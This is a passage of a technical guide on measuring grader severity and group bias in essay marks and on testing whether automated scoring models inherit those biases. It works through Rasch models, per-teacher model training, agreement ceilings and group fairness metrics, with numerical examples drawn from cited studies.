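The odds are the chance of the higher mark divided by the chance of the lower one. Taking the logarithm of the odds lets the model add and subtract the facets, in units called logits. At 0 logits the two marks are equally likely, at 1 the higher mark is 2.7 times as likely, and at −1 the lower mark is 2.7 times as likely. Ability means the level of the student's work. Difficulty can vary between the things being marked, since full marks may be harder to get for structure than for spelling. The step is how hard it is to get from one mark to the next, which can differ along the scale. A program searches for the values that make the recorded marks most likely. It usually sets the average grader's severity to 0, so a severity of 1 means 1 logit harsher than average.

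Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, applied the model to a German-language test for foreign university applicants. Twenty-nine trained and licensed graders had marked the writing of 1,359 people on three criteria, with two graders for each person. The graders' severity ranged from −2.08 logits for the most lenient to 2.17 for the most severe. Suppose an average grader would be equally likely to give a piece of writing either of the top two levels. Choosing between those two levels, the most severe grader would give the higher one about 10% of the time and the most lenient about 89%.

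Once the program has estimated severity, it can work out a "fair score", the mark a test taker could expect from a grader of average severity. Two test takers in the study both averaged 4.50, but their fair scores were 4.85 and 4.03. The second had been assigned two of the most lenient graders. Using fair scores would have changed the final level of 13.5% of the test takers in writing and 17.1% in speaking. The test later adopted fair scores. A developer could also train a model on marks adjusted this way.

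Differences this large seem to be common where graders have to use judgement. Eckes cites a meta-analysis by Hoyt and Kerns (1999), which pooled 79 studies of many kinds of ratings, not only of schoolwork. On average, 37% of the variation in ratings came from the raters' severity and their reactions to particular people. For qualities that raters had to infer, such as overall achievement, it was 49%. But on the American test with the expert-scored answers, where graders marked short answers on a three-point scale, *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found that little of the variation in accuracy came from the grader and much more came from the answer being marked. A school should therefore measure severity in its own marks instead of assuming a typical figure.

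### Adding a group term, with a worked estimate

The basic model assumes that a grader is equally severe with everyone. To look for group bias, the analyst adds a term for each combination of grader and group:

log-odds of the higher mark = student's ability − criterion's difficulty − grader's severity − grader's extra severity towards the student's group − step

In a small case, the estimate can be computed with a pocket calculator. Suppose teachers A and B each give a pass or fail to the same 200 essays, 100 written by English learners and 100 by native speakers. Essays that both teachers pass or both fail don't show which teacher is harsher, so the estimate uses only the essays on which they disagree.

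| | A passes, B fails | A fails, B passes | Ratio | B's extra severity (logarithm of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| English learners | 24 | 4 | 6 | 1.79 |

Teacher B is 0.69 logits harsher than Teacher A on native speakers and 1.79 logits harsher on English learners. The difference, 1.10 logits, is the estimated group term for B compared with A. The students' ability cancels out because both teachers marked the same essays.

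But the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 58 disagreements. Its 95% interval is about −0.2 to 2.4, so the true difference could be zero. With four times as many essays and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.4 to 1.8. The calculation also can't show whether B is too harsh on English learners or A is too lenient with them. If both teachers took the same amount off English learners' grades, the two ratios would tend to be equal and the estimated group term would be close to zero.

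Eckes looked for gender bias in this way among graders who could see each test taker's full name. In writing, three of the 29 graders treated men and women differently by the usual statistical standard, when chance alone would produce one or two. In speaking, where the voice also reveals gender, six of the 31 graders did, three of them harsher on men and three more lenient. None of these differences remained significant after correcting for the number of graders tested. Eckes also mentions an earlier study of American Advanced Placement English essays, which found no gender bias in the graders as a group but identified individual graders who marked boys' essays unexpectedly high or low.

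The marks alone can't show whether the graders as a group favoured women. Women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in writing and 0.20 higher in speaking. Eckes compared this with a meta-analysis of 165 studies, which found women slightly ahead in verbal skills, and concluded that the gaps were as expected and not evidence of bias. The meta-analysis is weaker support than it seems, because it found a larger advantage in speech (0.33 standard deviations) than in essay writing (0.09), while the test had the larger gap in writing. The writing and speaking results are on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but evidence this imprecise couldn't rule out a modest bias in women's favour.

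The same software can test for other habits. In more than a third of the combinations of grader and writing criterion, the marks differed notably from the model's predictions, so the graders were often harsher on one criterion than on another. The model can only detect biases related to features that have been coded, so a similar test could reveal the teacher who penalises chatty essays only if someone recorded which essays were chatty.

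### Why graders must mark some of the same work

Suppose teacher A's class averages 2.6 and teacher B's class averages 3.4, and each teacher marks only their own class. The marks can't show whether A is 0.8 harsher, A's class is 0.8 weaker, or both are partly true. In the Rasch model, raising A's severity by 1 logit and the ability of everyone in A's class by 1 logit leaves every prediction unchanged, so collecting more marks of the same kind doesn't help.

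Now suppose B also marks 50 essays from A's class, without seeing A's marks, and gives them an average of 3.1 where A gave 2.6. A is therefore about 0.5 harsher than B. The other 0.3 of the gap is a difference between the classes, since B gives A's class 3.1 and the other 3.4.

The overlap has to connect all the graders, but the connections can be indirect. If A shares essays with B, and B shares others with C, the model can compare A with C through B, though less precisely. But if A always marks with B, and C always marks with D, no shared essays link the two pairs. The analyst can then compare A with B and C with D, but can't tell whether the first pair is harsher than the second or had weaker essays. Many schools with fixed marking partners will have this problem even though every essay has two marks.

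The choice of shared essays also matters. If the 50 are all by native speakers, they can be used to measure A's severity but not A's treatment of English learners. Suppose the gap between two teachers' marks for the same essay typically varies by about 0.8 from one essay to the next. Fifty shared essays then give the difference in severity to within about 0.22 marks. If English learners wrote 25 of them, they give the difference in group bias only to within about 0.44, which is too imprecise to detect most of the biases that researchers have found. With 100 shared essays from each group, that margin falls to about 0.22. If five teachers each grade all 200 essays, they give 1,000 marks, a fifth as many as the school needed for its whole training set.

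If no essays were marked by more than one teacher, a school can still create some overlap by having teachers re-mark old essays. The new marks are an imperfect guide to the old marks if standards have drifted. Teachers may also mark more carefully when they know someone is checking, so it helps to mix the shared essays into ordinary marking, as the American test did.

### Double marking, blind re-marking and random names

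Comparing the grades that different graders gave the same work shows how the graders differ from one another. Testing whether they react to who the student is requires varying what they know about the student.

| Design | What it compares | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double marking | Two graders' marks for the same work | Differences between graders in severity or group bias | Any bias the two have in common |
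| Blind re-marking | A mark from someone who knows who the student is and a mark from someone who doesn't | Bias set off by identity, even if every teacher has it | Bias set off by the writing itself |
| Random identity | Marks for the same work under names or details chosen at random | The effect of the name or details alone | Bias set off by the writing, or by what a teacher knows about a real student |

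In blind re-marking, the bias is how much the difference between the teachers' marks and the blind graders' marks varies between groups of students. Suppose a school's own teachers give native speakers an average of 3.6 and English learners 3.0, and blind graders give the same essays 3.4 and 3.1. The teachers mark native speakers 0.2 higher than the blind graders do, and English learners 0.1 lower. Their bias against English learners, relative to the blind graders, is the difference between +0.2 and −0.1, which is 0.3. This subtraction removes any general difference in severity between the teachers and the blind graders, which the average difference between their marks would include.

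The second mark can also come from the same teachers, as in Gurung and colleagues (2022), where teachers re-marked mathematics answers. Because teachers don't always give the same work the same mark twice, a school that tries this should leave the names on a random half of the work. The change in that half shows how much the marks shift when nothing is hidden.

Randomly assigning student identities to essays gives the strongest evidence that identity affects marks. If a coin toss decides which name goes on an essay, the essays under the two sets of names are equally good on average, so a gap in marks that persists over many essays must come from the names. But this method requires new marking, usually of work by students the graders don't know. The result shows how graders tend to behave, and the marks already in the training set could be more or less biased than that.

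### What studies of human grading have found

Researchers usually report these biases in standard deviations, which measure how widely marks are spread. If a school's marks on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a bias of 0.25 standard deviations is a quarter of a point.

Lavy (2008), in *Do Gender Stereotypes Reduce Girls' or Boys' Human Capital Outcomes?*, compared two sets of exam scores from Israeli secondary schools. Students took a school exam, marked by their own teacher, and then a state exam on the same material, marked by outsiders who didn't know the students' identities. In all nine subjects, boys scored lower relative to girls when their own teacher marked the exam, by roughly 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. The weakness is that students sat two different exams, and boys might have prepared harder for the second. Lavy tested several such explanations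 and found no support for them. The size of the gap also varied with the teacher's characteristics, which suggests that the marking contributed to it.

Two Swedish studies had outsiders re-mark a random sample of national tests in Swedish. In *Are Boys Discriminated in Swedish High Schools?*, Hinnerich, Höglin and Johannesson (2011) found that blind graders gave marks about 13% lower on average than the students' own teachers, but that the drop was almost the same for boys and girls. The estimated gender bias was close to zero, with a margin of 4.5% of the average mark either way. Their 2015 study used the same design to compare students of Swedish and foreign backgrounds, and found that teachers' marks favoured those with a Swedish background by about 0.2 standard deviations. So an audit that finds no gender bias doesn't rule out other biases in the grades.

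*Discrimination in Grading* (Hanna and Linden, 2012) is the best-known experiment with random identities. Children in India took an exam to compete for a prize, and the researchers put a randomly chosen age, gender and caste on the cover sheet of each copy before local teachers marked it. Exams labelled as lower caste scored 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations below those labelled as high caste. There was no overall bias by gender or age. In the 2009 working paper, the caste penalty came from lower-caste teachers, so graders from a disadvantaged group may still be biased against it.

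Bias in grades may depend as much on the marking instructions as on the marker. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, showed 1,549 American teachers a short piece of writing by a second-grader. The two versions differed only in the name of the writer's brother, which suggested that the family was Black or white. Teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to rate the white version at or above grade level. When they used a rubric that spelled out what each score required, Quinn found no evidence of bias. The study used only one piece of writing and one pair of names, and finding no evidence of bias doesn't prove there was none. Still, the result suggests that marks for overall impression are riskier training data than marks on specific criteria.

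Clearer rubrics also help graders agree. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that "clearly support the argument". Under the revised version, answers needed the required concept and two supporting details. Changes like this raised agreement by up to 30%. A precise rubric can leave out things that matter, so someone should check that good work still scores well under it.

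*Bias in Grading*, a meta-analysis by Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), pooled 23 comparisons involving 1,935 graders. Irrelevant information about a student changed marks by 0.36 standard deviations on average. That is far more than the caste effect in India, partly because the information included poor earlier work and negative educational labels, which may sway a grader more than a name does. An auditor checking for race or gender bias shouldn't plan on finding an effect that large.

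Small biases still matter, because a model trained on the grades keeps whatever bias the graders share, but a single school can hardly detect them. If it puts one of two names at random on each essay, it needs about 500 marks for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.25 standard deviations, and about 12,500 for a bias of 0.05. Putting both names on copies of the same essays, and giving the copies to different graders, reduces these numbers because differences in essay quality cancel out. Even so, a school that finds no bias should report how large a bias its test could have missed.

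### Biases that all the graders share

The Rasch model estimates bias from differences between graders, so it can't detect a bias that they all share. If all five teachers take 0.4 off every essay in dialect, the model finds no group term for any of them and instead gives lower ability estimates to the students who write in dialect. Its fair scores still include the full deduction, because they adjust each teacher's grades only to the average of the five.

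Such methods count a bias that all graders share as part of an essay's true score. In Uto's model, the true score is the average mark the essay would get from the whole population of graders. If that whole population marks down essays for dialect, the true score includes the penalty, and a grading model that copied it exactly would count as perfect.

The auditor therefore needs reference scores, and can get them by mixing expert-scored answers into ordinary marking, as in the American test. If the teachers' scores are 0.4 lower than the experts' on dialect essays but not on others, the auditor can see the deduction.

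If the experts may also dislike dialect, the remaining option is to experiment on the writing. Researchers prepare two versions of each essay, one in dialect and one in standard English, with the same argument and structure, and randomly assign each grader one version. If the dialect versions average 3.2 and the standard versions 3.6, the deduction for dialect is 0.4, even if graders who read the same version always give it the same grade.

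## Testing whether a trained model reproduces its graders

Checking the marks can show that one teacher is harsher than another, or harsher towards one group, but not how much of this the model learns. Averaging the teachers' biases gives only a rough prediction of the model's bias. A school can measure the effect directly by training a separate model on each teacher's marks and checking whether the models differ in the same ways as the teachers.

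### One model per teacher

The teachers in the test must have marked comparable work. Ideally they all mark the same essays, so that the training sets differ only in the marks. Sharing out the essays at random requires less marking and makes each teacher's pile about equally good. The school trains one model on each teacher's marked essays, with the same program and settings. Every model then scores the same set of essays, none of which were in any training set.

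Suppose three teachers have each marked 300 training essays. To measure their severity, the school has all three mark another 60 essays and subtracts each teacher's average mark from the average of all three. It measures the models' severity the same way, on 200 new essays.

| | Teacher's average mark | Teacher's severity | Model's average score | Model's severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | −0.6 | 3.6 | −0.5 |
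| B | 3.3 | −0.1 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 2.5 | +0.7 | 2.5 | +0.6 |

Teacher A is lenient and teacher C is severe, and so are the models trained on their marks. To put a number on this, the school fits a straight line that predicts a model's severity from its teacher's (a regression). Because both columns of severities average zero, the slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the teachers' squares:

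slope = (0.30 + 0.01 + 0.42) ÷ (0.36 + 0.01 + 0.49) = 0.73 ÷ 0.86 = 0.85

If one teacher marks a point lower than another, the model trained on the harsher teacher's marks gives scores about 0.85 points lower. This is a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean that the models reproduce the whole difference between teachers and 0 would mean that they reproduce none of it.

The test works even if nobody knows what scores the essays deserve. All three models scored the same 200 essays, so differences between their average scores can't come from the essays. But the test compares the teachers only with one another, so it can't detect severity that all three share.

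A slope near 1 is expected, because a model that minimises squared error and is free to move all its predictions up or down will match the average of its labels. If the slope is well below 1, a teacher may have marked the shared essays more leniently than the training essays, or the 60 shared essays may have given too rough a measure of the teachers' severities. Errors in those values tend to flatten the line.

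Each teacher needs to have marked enough essays to train a usable model. In *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process*, Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2012) trained Pearson's scoring engine on sets of 50 or more essays, for four essay questions aimed at college-age students. Accuracy rose with the number of training essays up to about 200, and adding more improved it by less than 5%. They recommend at least 200 to 300 essays, and about 500 for a high-stakes exam. These figures come from an older engine and apply to a single essay question, so a teacher whose 1,000 essays are spread across ten questions may not have marked enough on any of them.

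### If teachers marked only their own classes

The test can give a false alarm if each teacher marked only their own class. Suppose a teacher of average severity has a weak class, whose essays deserve 2.6 on average, while the new essays deserve 3.4. If the model detects only half of any difference in quality from the text, it scores the new essays at 2.6 plus half of the 0.8 difference, or 3.0 on average. The model looks 0.4 too severe, although the teacher marked fairly.

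A school in this position can have the teachers re-mark a random selection of old essays from all the classes and train the separate models on those.

### Repeated training runs and shuffled teachers

Two models trained on the same marks can still differ, because many training programs start from random parameters and process the essays in a random order. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) deals with this by training its scorer 10 times and reporting the average, lowest and highest agreement.

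The school could likewise train 10 models per teacher, each with a different random start and a different 250 of the teacher's 300 essays. If teacher C's models range in severity from 0.5 to 0.7 and teacher A's from −0.6 to −0.4, chance differences in training are unlikely to explain the gap. If the two ranges overlap heavily, the school needs more essays before it can conclude anything.

A further control is to shuffle the teachers. The school pools the 900 marked essays, keeps each mark with its essay, and deals them at random into three piles of 300. Each pile now has about 100 essays from each teacher, so models trained on the piles should be about equally severe, and whatever gaps remain are due to chance. (If the teachers all marked the same essays, the school instead shuffles the three marks within each essay.)

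In the example, the models for A and C are 1.1 marks apart. If the school repeats the shuffle 99 times and the gap between the most lenient and most severe models never reaches 1.1, the chance of getting such a gap by luck is about 1 in 100. That takes 297 training runs, three per shuffle, which is quick for a small feature-based model but expensive for a large language model. With only 19 shuffles, the lowest chance the school can show is 1 in 20.

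The order of the models is much weaker evidence. The models would line up in the same order as the teachers by chance one time in six with three teachers, and one time in 120 with five.

If the models are built on a language model, the school should also train them all from the same version of it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had successive versions of several commercial models grade the same essays without any training on marks. Sunkavalli estimated how much severity could change by chance by randomly reversing the direction of the differences between versions. All five changes of version shifted severity by more than chance would explain, the largest by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a vendor changed the underlying model after the school trained teacher A's model but before it trained teacher C's, a similar shift could look like a difference between the teachers.

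### Testing for a penalty on a style or a group

The same models can show whether a narrower bias has been learned. In the school with five teachers, one teacher takes a mark off chatty essays. The school trains a model on each teacher's grades and has all five models score the same 100 chatty essays and 100 formal ones. On average, the model trained on that teacher's grades scores the chatty essays 0.9 lower than the formal ones, while the other four score them 0.2 lower.

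The 0.2 may arise because the chatty essays are slightly worse or because all five teachers slightly dislike the style. The other 0.7 isn't ambiguous in this way, because all five models scored the same essays. If it remains after the repeated runs and the shuffling, it came from the fifth teacher's marks. If this teacher takes off 1 mark more than the others do for chattiness on the shared essays, the model has reproduced about 70% of the bias.

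This gives the school a rough forecast for the model it plans to use, trained on everyone's marks. If the fifth teacher marked a fifth of the chatty essays, that model should take about 0.14 more off chatty essays than it would have without this teacher's bias. But the forecast depends on the accuracy of the fifth teacher's model, and if only 30 of that teacher's 300 training essays were chatty, the 0.7 is uncertain. The school can reduce this uncertainty by giving every teacher extra chatty essays to mark for the test. The procedure is the same for a bias against a group, with essays by English learners and native speakers in place of chatty and formal ones.

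### Evidence from real graders

Stefanie Wind and four colleagues used data from a large writing assessment to study how severity or bunching in the training marks affects a scoring engine. They concluded in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* that the engine's scores "may replicate these effects". Three of the five worked for testing organisations, which have no obvious interest in this result. The study is direct evidence for those two effects, but it doesn't establish that an engine will reproduce a bias against a group of students. Uto and Okano also retrained a scoring model with different graders to test a repair.

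Bunching is harder to test for than severity, because trained models bunch their scores whichever teacher they learn from. A model that predicts average marks rarely predicts a 1 or a 5. An auditor should therefore compare models trained on different teachers' marks. Suppose teacher A's marks have a standard deviation of 1.0 and teacher C's have one of 0.6, while the scores from their models have standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.4. Training has narrowed the spread in both cases, but teacher C's model still has the narrower spread, just as teacher C does.

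Zhang and colleagues' maths data show how far graders can diverge. In the full dataset, 891 teachers marked 141,612 answers. On the 523 answers marked by more than one teacher, the kappa between teachers was only 0.083, barely better than chance. But the teachers' habits were regular enough for a model to learn, since the researchers' model predicted the marks slightly better when it included each teacher's tendencies.

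In one of their examples, a teacher gave the answer "idk" (I don't know) 3 out of 4. The model that allowed a teacher's tendencies to vary with the answer also predicted a 3. With those tendencies switched off, the same model predicted a 0, as did a simpler model that gave each teacher one fixed set of tendencies. They presumably chose this case because it is striking, but it shows that a model can learn a habit as specific as rewarding non-answers if it is told which teacher is grading.

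The researchers also sorted the teachers into six groups by their learned tendencies. Average marks ranged from 1.69 in the harshest group to 3.45 in the most generous, and one group tended to give either no credit or full credit. Almost half of the teachers were in a group with little bias towards any particular mark. The groups marked different work, with answers averaging 13 words in one group and 36 in another, so the average marks exaggerate or understate the differences in severity by an unknown amount.

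With a model like this, the school can run a version of the per-teacher test after training only one model. The model receives the teacher's identifier along with the essay, and the school scores each new essay five times, entering a different teacher each time. Any difference between the five scores comes from what the model has learned about the teachers. But the result applies only to models that receive identifiers. Zhang and colleagues made sure that every teacher appeared in the training data, and their model needed the identifier to predict that one teacher would give "idk" a 3. A model that receives only text would have to combine that teacher's marks for non-answers with everyone else's.

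### What a teacher's past marks can predict

The results from Borchers and colleagues do not prove inherited bias, though they are easy to misread that way. The researchers had 30,585 answers by 2,648 students and tested their models on the most recent fifth. They measured each model's AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it ranks a random high-marked answer above a random low-marked one. With three high-marked and two low-marked answers, there are six such pairs, and a model that ranks five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. A model using only a teacher's past marks had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.626 for a model using the text of the answer.

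Differences between classes can produce a high AUC for the teacher's record even if the teachers are equally strict. Suppose two equally strict teachers mark the same number of answers. In one class 80% of the answers deserve a high mark, and in the other 40% do. A model that uses only each teacher's average ranks every answer from the first class above every answer from the second, and orders answers within each class at random, which gives it an AUC of 0.71.

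The experiment shows that the labels contain a lot of information connected with the teacher, but it doesn't show that a text-only model inherits it. Such a model never sees the teacher's past marks, so it can learn about the teacher's severity only through clues in the writing. If the answers had clearly revealed who marked them, the text-only model could have used those clues to get close to 0.799. It reached only 0.626, so either there were few clues or the model was too simple to use them.

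The comparison is still useful for choosing work to re-mark. The models' predictions differed on whether more than 1,800 test answers would get a high mark. For about 1,410 of these, both models with the teacher's record predicted a high mark and the text-only model predicted a low one. The researchers read about 300 of the disagreements and found that even remarks like "I don't know I just kinda did it" had sometimes received credit. For only 60 answers, both models that used the text predicted a high mark and the model that used only the teacher's record predicted a low one. The researchers recommend these for human review, because a harsh teacher may have overlooked good work.

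### When a better model agrees less with the marks

If a developer removes biased marks from the training set, the model's agreement with the remaining teachers' marks can fall even though the model has improved. *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (Amorim, Cançado and Veloso, 2018) demonstrates this most clearly. Its data were 1,840 practice-style exam essays by Brazilian high-school students. One grader marked each essay and had to write a comment justifying the mark.

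The researchers looked for bias in the wording of these comments. A linguist drew up lists of Portuguese expressions that suggest a subjective judgement, such as "unfortunately", "absolutely" and "it is preferable". A program measured how close each comment was to five such lists. It then grouped the essays by how far the grader's mark was from a model's score and worked out the typical comment for each group. When removing essays from training, the researchers started with those whose comments were furthest from typical.

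The researchers tested five kinds of model in two ways. One test used ordinary marks, which could contain the same biases as the training marks. The other used 50 separate essays to which three linguists had given similar scores, with unlimited time and instructions to be impartial. The best model was a small neural network, with these kappas:

| Share of training essays removed | Agreement with ordinary marks | Agreement with careful marks |
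|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 20% | 0.393 | 0.562 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 40% | 0.384 | 0.569 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

When 30% of the essays were removed, agreement fell from 0.446 to 0.386 on the ordinary marks and rose from 0.521 to 0.571 on the careful ones. Agreement changed in the same directions for the other four models. A developer with only the ordinary marks would have concluded that the cleaning was a mistake at every level of removal. Amorim and colleagues attribute the fall to the suspect marks that remained in the test set, because a model trained on similar marks predicts them better.

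The evidence that the models became fairer is weaker. A kappa of about 0.5 from 50 essays has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. The change in kappa is more certain, because the same essays were used before and after the cleaning. But the five models' results are not independent, since the models shared their training marks, their features and the 50 test essays. Those essays are also unusual in that the three experts agreed on them, so they may have been easy to mark.

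A subjective comment isn't proof of a biased mark. A grader who writes "unfortunately" may just be sorry that the essay is bad. The study had one grader per essay and no information about the students' groups, so it couldn't show whether the removed marks were unfair. The program may also have removed many of the best and worst essays, because very high and very low marks tended to come with unusual comments. If the 50 careful essays were mostly middling, a model trained on middling work could have matched them better for that reason.

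Ordinary agreement is still not a reliable test of a repair. Whatever the cleaning removed, the two sets of marks led to opposite conclusions about the same models. To decide which conclusion to believe, a developer has to know how each set was made.

### What high agreement can certify

A high kappa on held-out essays shows that a model predicts these graders' marks on this kind of work. Uto shows that comparing a model's agreement with human graders to the graders' agreement with each other is too generous to the model. Developers often say that a model is as good as a human grader because its agreement is higher in this comparison.

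The reason is that the usual target is the average of two graders' marks, which is less noisy than either mark alone. Suppose half the variation in a single grader's marks reflects real differences between essays and half is noise. Two such graders have a kappa of about 0.5 with each other. Averaging their marks halves the noise, so two-thirds of the variation in the average is real. A perfect model's agreement with that average is about 0.82, the square root of two-thirds. A model as noisy as one grader gets about 0.58, the square root of ½ × ⅔.

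These are almost exactly the figures Uto estimates for ELLIPSE, a public set of essays by English learners. Human graders had an average kappa of 0.501 with each other, a model that makes errors as large as one grader's would reach 0.577, and a perfect model would reach 0.816. A standard fine-tuned language model scored 0.538, which is higher than the agreement between graders, but it still made larger errors than a single grader. On ASAP, the first three figures were 0.754, 0.805 and 0.926, and the same kind of model scored 0.752. Wilkens and colleagues also found that models outperformed human graders on the French essays on every measure they used, and they question performance estimates for models trained on marks from a single grader.

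By the same calculation, if the kappa of 0.083 in the maths data were typical, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.29 against a single teacher's mark. Yet Zhang and colleagues' model reached 0.617 without being told who the teacher was. The 523 answers may have been unusual. Or the model may have picked up clues about the teacher from the questions, which it also received, since teachers choose which ones to assign. In that case, part of the high agreement would come from the model having learned how severely different teachers grade.

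Uto warns that these ceilings don't account for a bias that graders share, and adding more graders doesn't remove it. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated each of 140 recordings. A typical rater's correlation with the average of all 80 was about 0.6, while the theoretical maximum for a model was 0.99, because the average contained almost no noise. But if all 80 raters penalized an accent, the average would still include that penalty.

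How much a severity shows up also depends on the statistic. Correlation ignores it completely, since taking a mark off every essay leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli found that 12 language models had similar correlations with human scores on Brazilian essays, between 0.47 and 0.56, although their severities differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Kappa does register a difference in severity, as an approximation that Uto uses makes clear:

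kappa ≈ correlation × 2ab ÷ (a² + b² + d²)

Here a and b are the standard deviations of the two sets of marks, and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose a model has learned from a severe group of teachers to mark half a point low. Suppose also that its correlation with any competent grader is 0.8 and that both standard deviations are 1. Kappa is then 0.80 against the severe teachers' marks, where d is 0, and 0.71 against careful marks, where d is 0.5. The model's severity lowers kappa only if the marks in the test set come from someone less severe.

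A bias against a small group barely affects kappa. Suppose all the teachers take half a mark off dialect essays, which make up 5% of the total. One model copies the penalty and has an average squared error of 0.5 against the teachers' marks, where chance would give 2, so its kappa is 0.75. A second model is identical except that it marks dialect essays fairly. That adds 0.25 to its squared error on 5% of the essays, or 0.0125 overall, which lowers its kappa by 0.006 to 0.744.

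Foltz and colleagues found that across 87 essay questions, the engine agreed with human scores more often on questions where the graders agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.73). So a difference in kappa between two schools may come from a difference between their graders. The same model can also agree well with graders at one school and poorly at another. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three general language models marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best kappa was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan.

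Corsi and colleagues also point out that two assessors can arrive at the same mark from different evidence. In their data, linguistic features of the writing were more strongly related to the models' marks than to the human marks. A model can therefore match a teacher on most essays by giving marks for long words when the teacher gave them for the argument. The two will disagree about a student who argues well in plain language, but kappa will hardly change if the test set contains few such students.

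## Comparing the model's scores across groups of students

Kappa hardly changes when a model marks one small group unfairly, so an auditor also needs to compare the model's scores with the graders' marks separately for each group. The auditor can do most of these comparisons in a spreadsheet. They can show whether the model adds a bias of its own, but not whether it copied one from the graders, because the graders' marks are treated as correct.

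### The usual measures

Four measures are common. The *Evaluation Metrics* documentation for RSMTool, a free program that evaluates scoring models, gives formulas for all four. The last three come from *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* by Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019). Here H is the human mark for an essay and M is the model's score.

- The standardised mean difference is the group's average M minus its average H, divided by the standard deviation of the human marks.
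- Overall score accuracy compares the average of (M − H)² between groups. A group with a higher average gets less accurate scores.
- Overall score difference compares the average of M − H between groups.
- Conditional score difference also compares M − H, but only between students who got the same human mark.

Under a widely used framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), developers should investigate any group whose standardised mean difference is more than 0.1 in either direction.

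Suppose two models score the same eight essays, four by native speakers and four by English learners. The table lists each model's score for each essay under the teacher's mark.

| Teacher's mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, native speakers | | 2.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Model 1, English learners | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 | |
| Model 2, native speakers | | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
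| Model 2, English learners | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | |

The teacher gave the native speakers 3.5 on average and the English learners 2.5. Both models' scores stay away from the ends of the scale, as trained models' scores usually do. The results on the four measures are as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference, native speakers | 0 | −0.2 |
| Standardised mean difference, English learners | 0 | +0.2 |
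| Average squared error, native speakers | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Average squared error, English learners | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Overall score difference (English learners minus native speakers) | 0 | +0.5 |
| Conditional score difference (English learners minus native speakers) | −0.5 | 0 |

Model 1 looks fair on every measure except the conditional difference, where an English learner gets half a mark less than a native speaker who got the same mark from the teacher. Model 2 gives the same score to every essay that the teacher gave a 2, whoever wrote it. It still appears to favour English learners overall, because it moves every score towards the middle and English learners have more of the low marks.

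Researchers usually report the last three measures as R², the share of the variation in the model's errors that group membership explains. In the example, the overall difference for Model 2 and the conditional difference for Model 1 are both 0.17, and the other values are 0. R² doesn't show which group the model puts at a disadvantage, so an auditor should also ask for the signed differences.

Loukina and colleagues found the same contradictions with real marks. They used 26,710 answers to an English speaking test, in equal numbers from native speakers of six languages. One of their deliberately artificial models predicted the human mark from that same mark plus random noise, so it had no information about anyone's native language. It still scored German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high, both over the limit. The German speakers averaged 3.35 on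 the four-point scale and the Japanese speakers 2.29, so a pull towards the middle lowered the German speakers' scores and raised the Japanese speakers' scores. When the researchers compared samples with the same spread of human marks in every group, the differences fell below 0.02.

Another of their models graded speech using only the test taker's native country and the country where they took the test. This is a very unfair way to grade, yet native language explained just 0.2% of the variation in the model's errors, because the model gave each group roughly the right average score. On the conditional measure, native language explained 20.7%. The conditional measure isn't sufficient either, since a model that assigned scores at random showed no significant conditional difference.

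The standardised mean differences did flag the model based on countries, because Loukina and colleagues used a version that first rescales the model's scores to the same spread as the human marks. RSMTool now does something similar for groups. An auditor who receives a standardised mean difference from a vendor should therefore ask which formula the vendor used.

Accuracy needs a separate check because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. If a model scores half of a group's essays one mark too high and the other half one mark too low, the group's average is correct even though every student's score is wrong. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) points out that studies of automated scoring have mostly compared averages, and that similar averages don't imply similar precision.

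A model can also be less accurate for one group without reacting to the group itself. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that scoring errors are concentrated in middling answers, which mix correct and incorrect material. Suppose a model gets 25% of partly correct answers wrong and 5% of all others. If 60% of one group's answers are partly correct, the model gets 17% of that group's answers wrong. If only 20% of another group's answers are partly correct, it gets 9% of them wrong. The first group is still worse off, but the remedy is to score partly correct answers more accurately.

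### When the human marks are noisy

Model 1 may not be biased. Suppose the teachers are fair but inconsistent, so that half the variation in marks within each group is noise. Native speakers average 3.5, so many of their essays that got a 2 are better essays that got an unlucky mark, and their 2s deserve 2.75 on average. English learners average 2.5, so fewer of their 2s are unlucky marks, and those essays deserve 2.25 on average. A model that gave every essay the score it deserved would, over many essays, produce the same averages as Model 1.

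The conditional difference that noise produces is easy to estimate:

gap from noise = share of the variation within groups that is noise × difference between the groups' average marks

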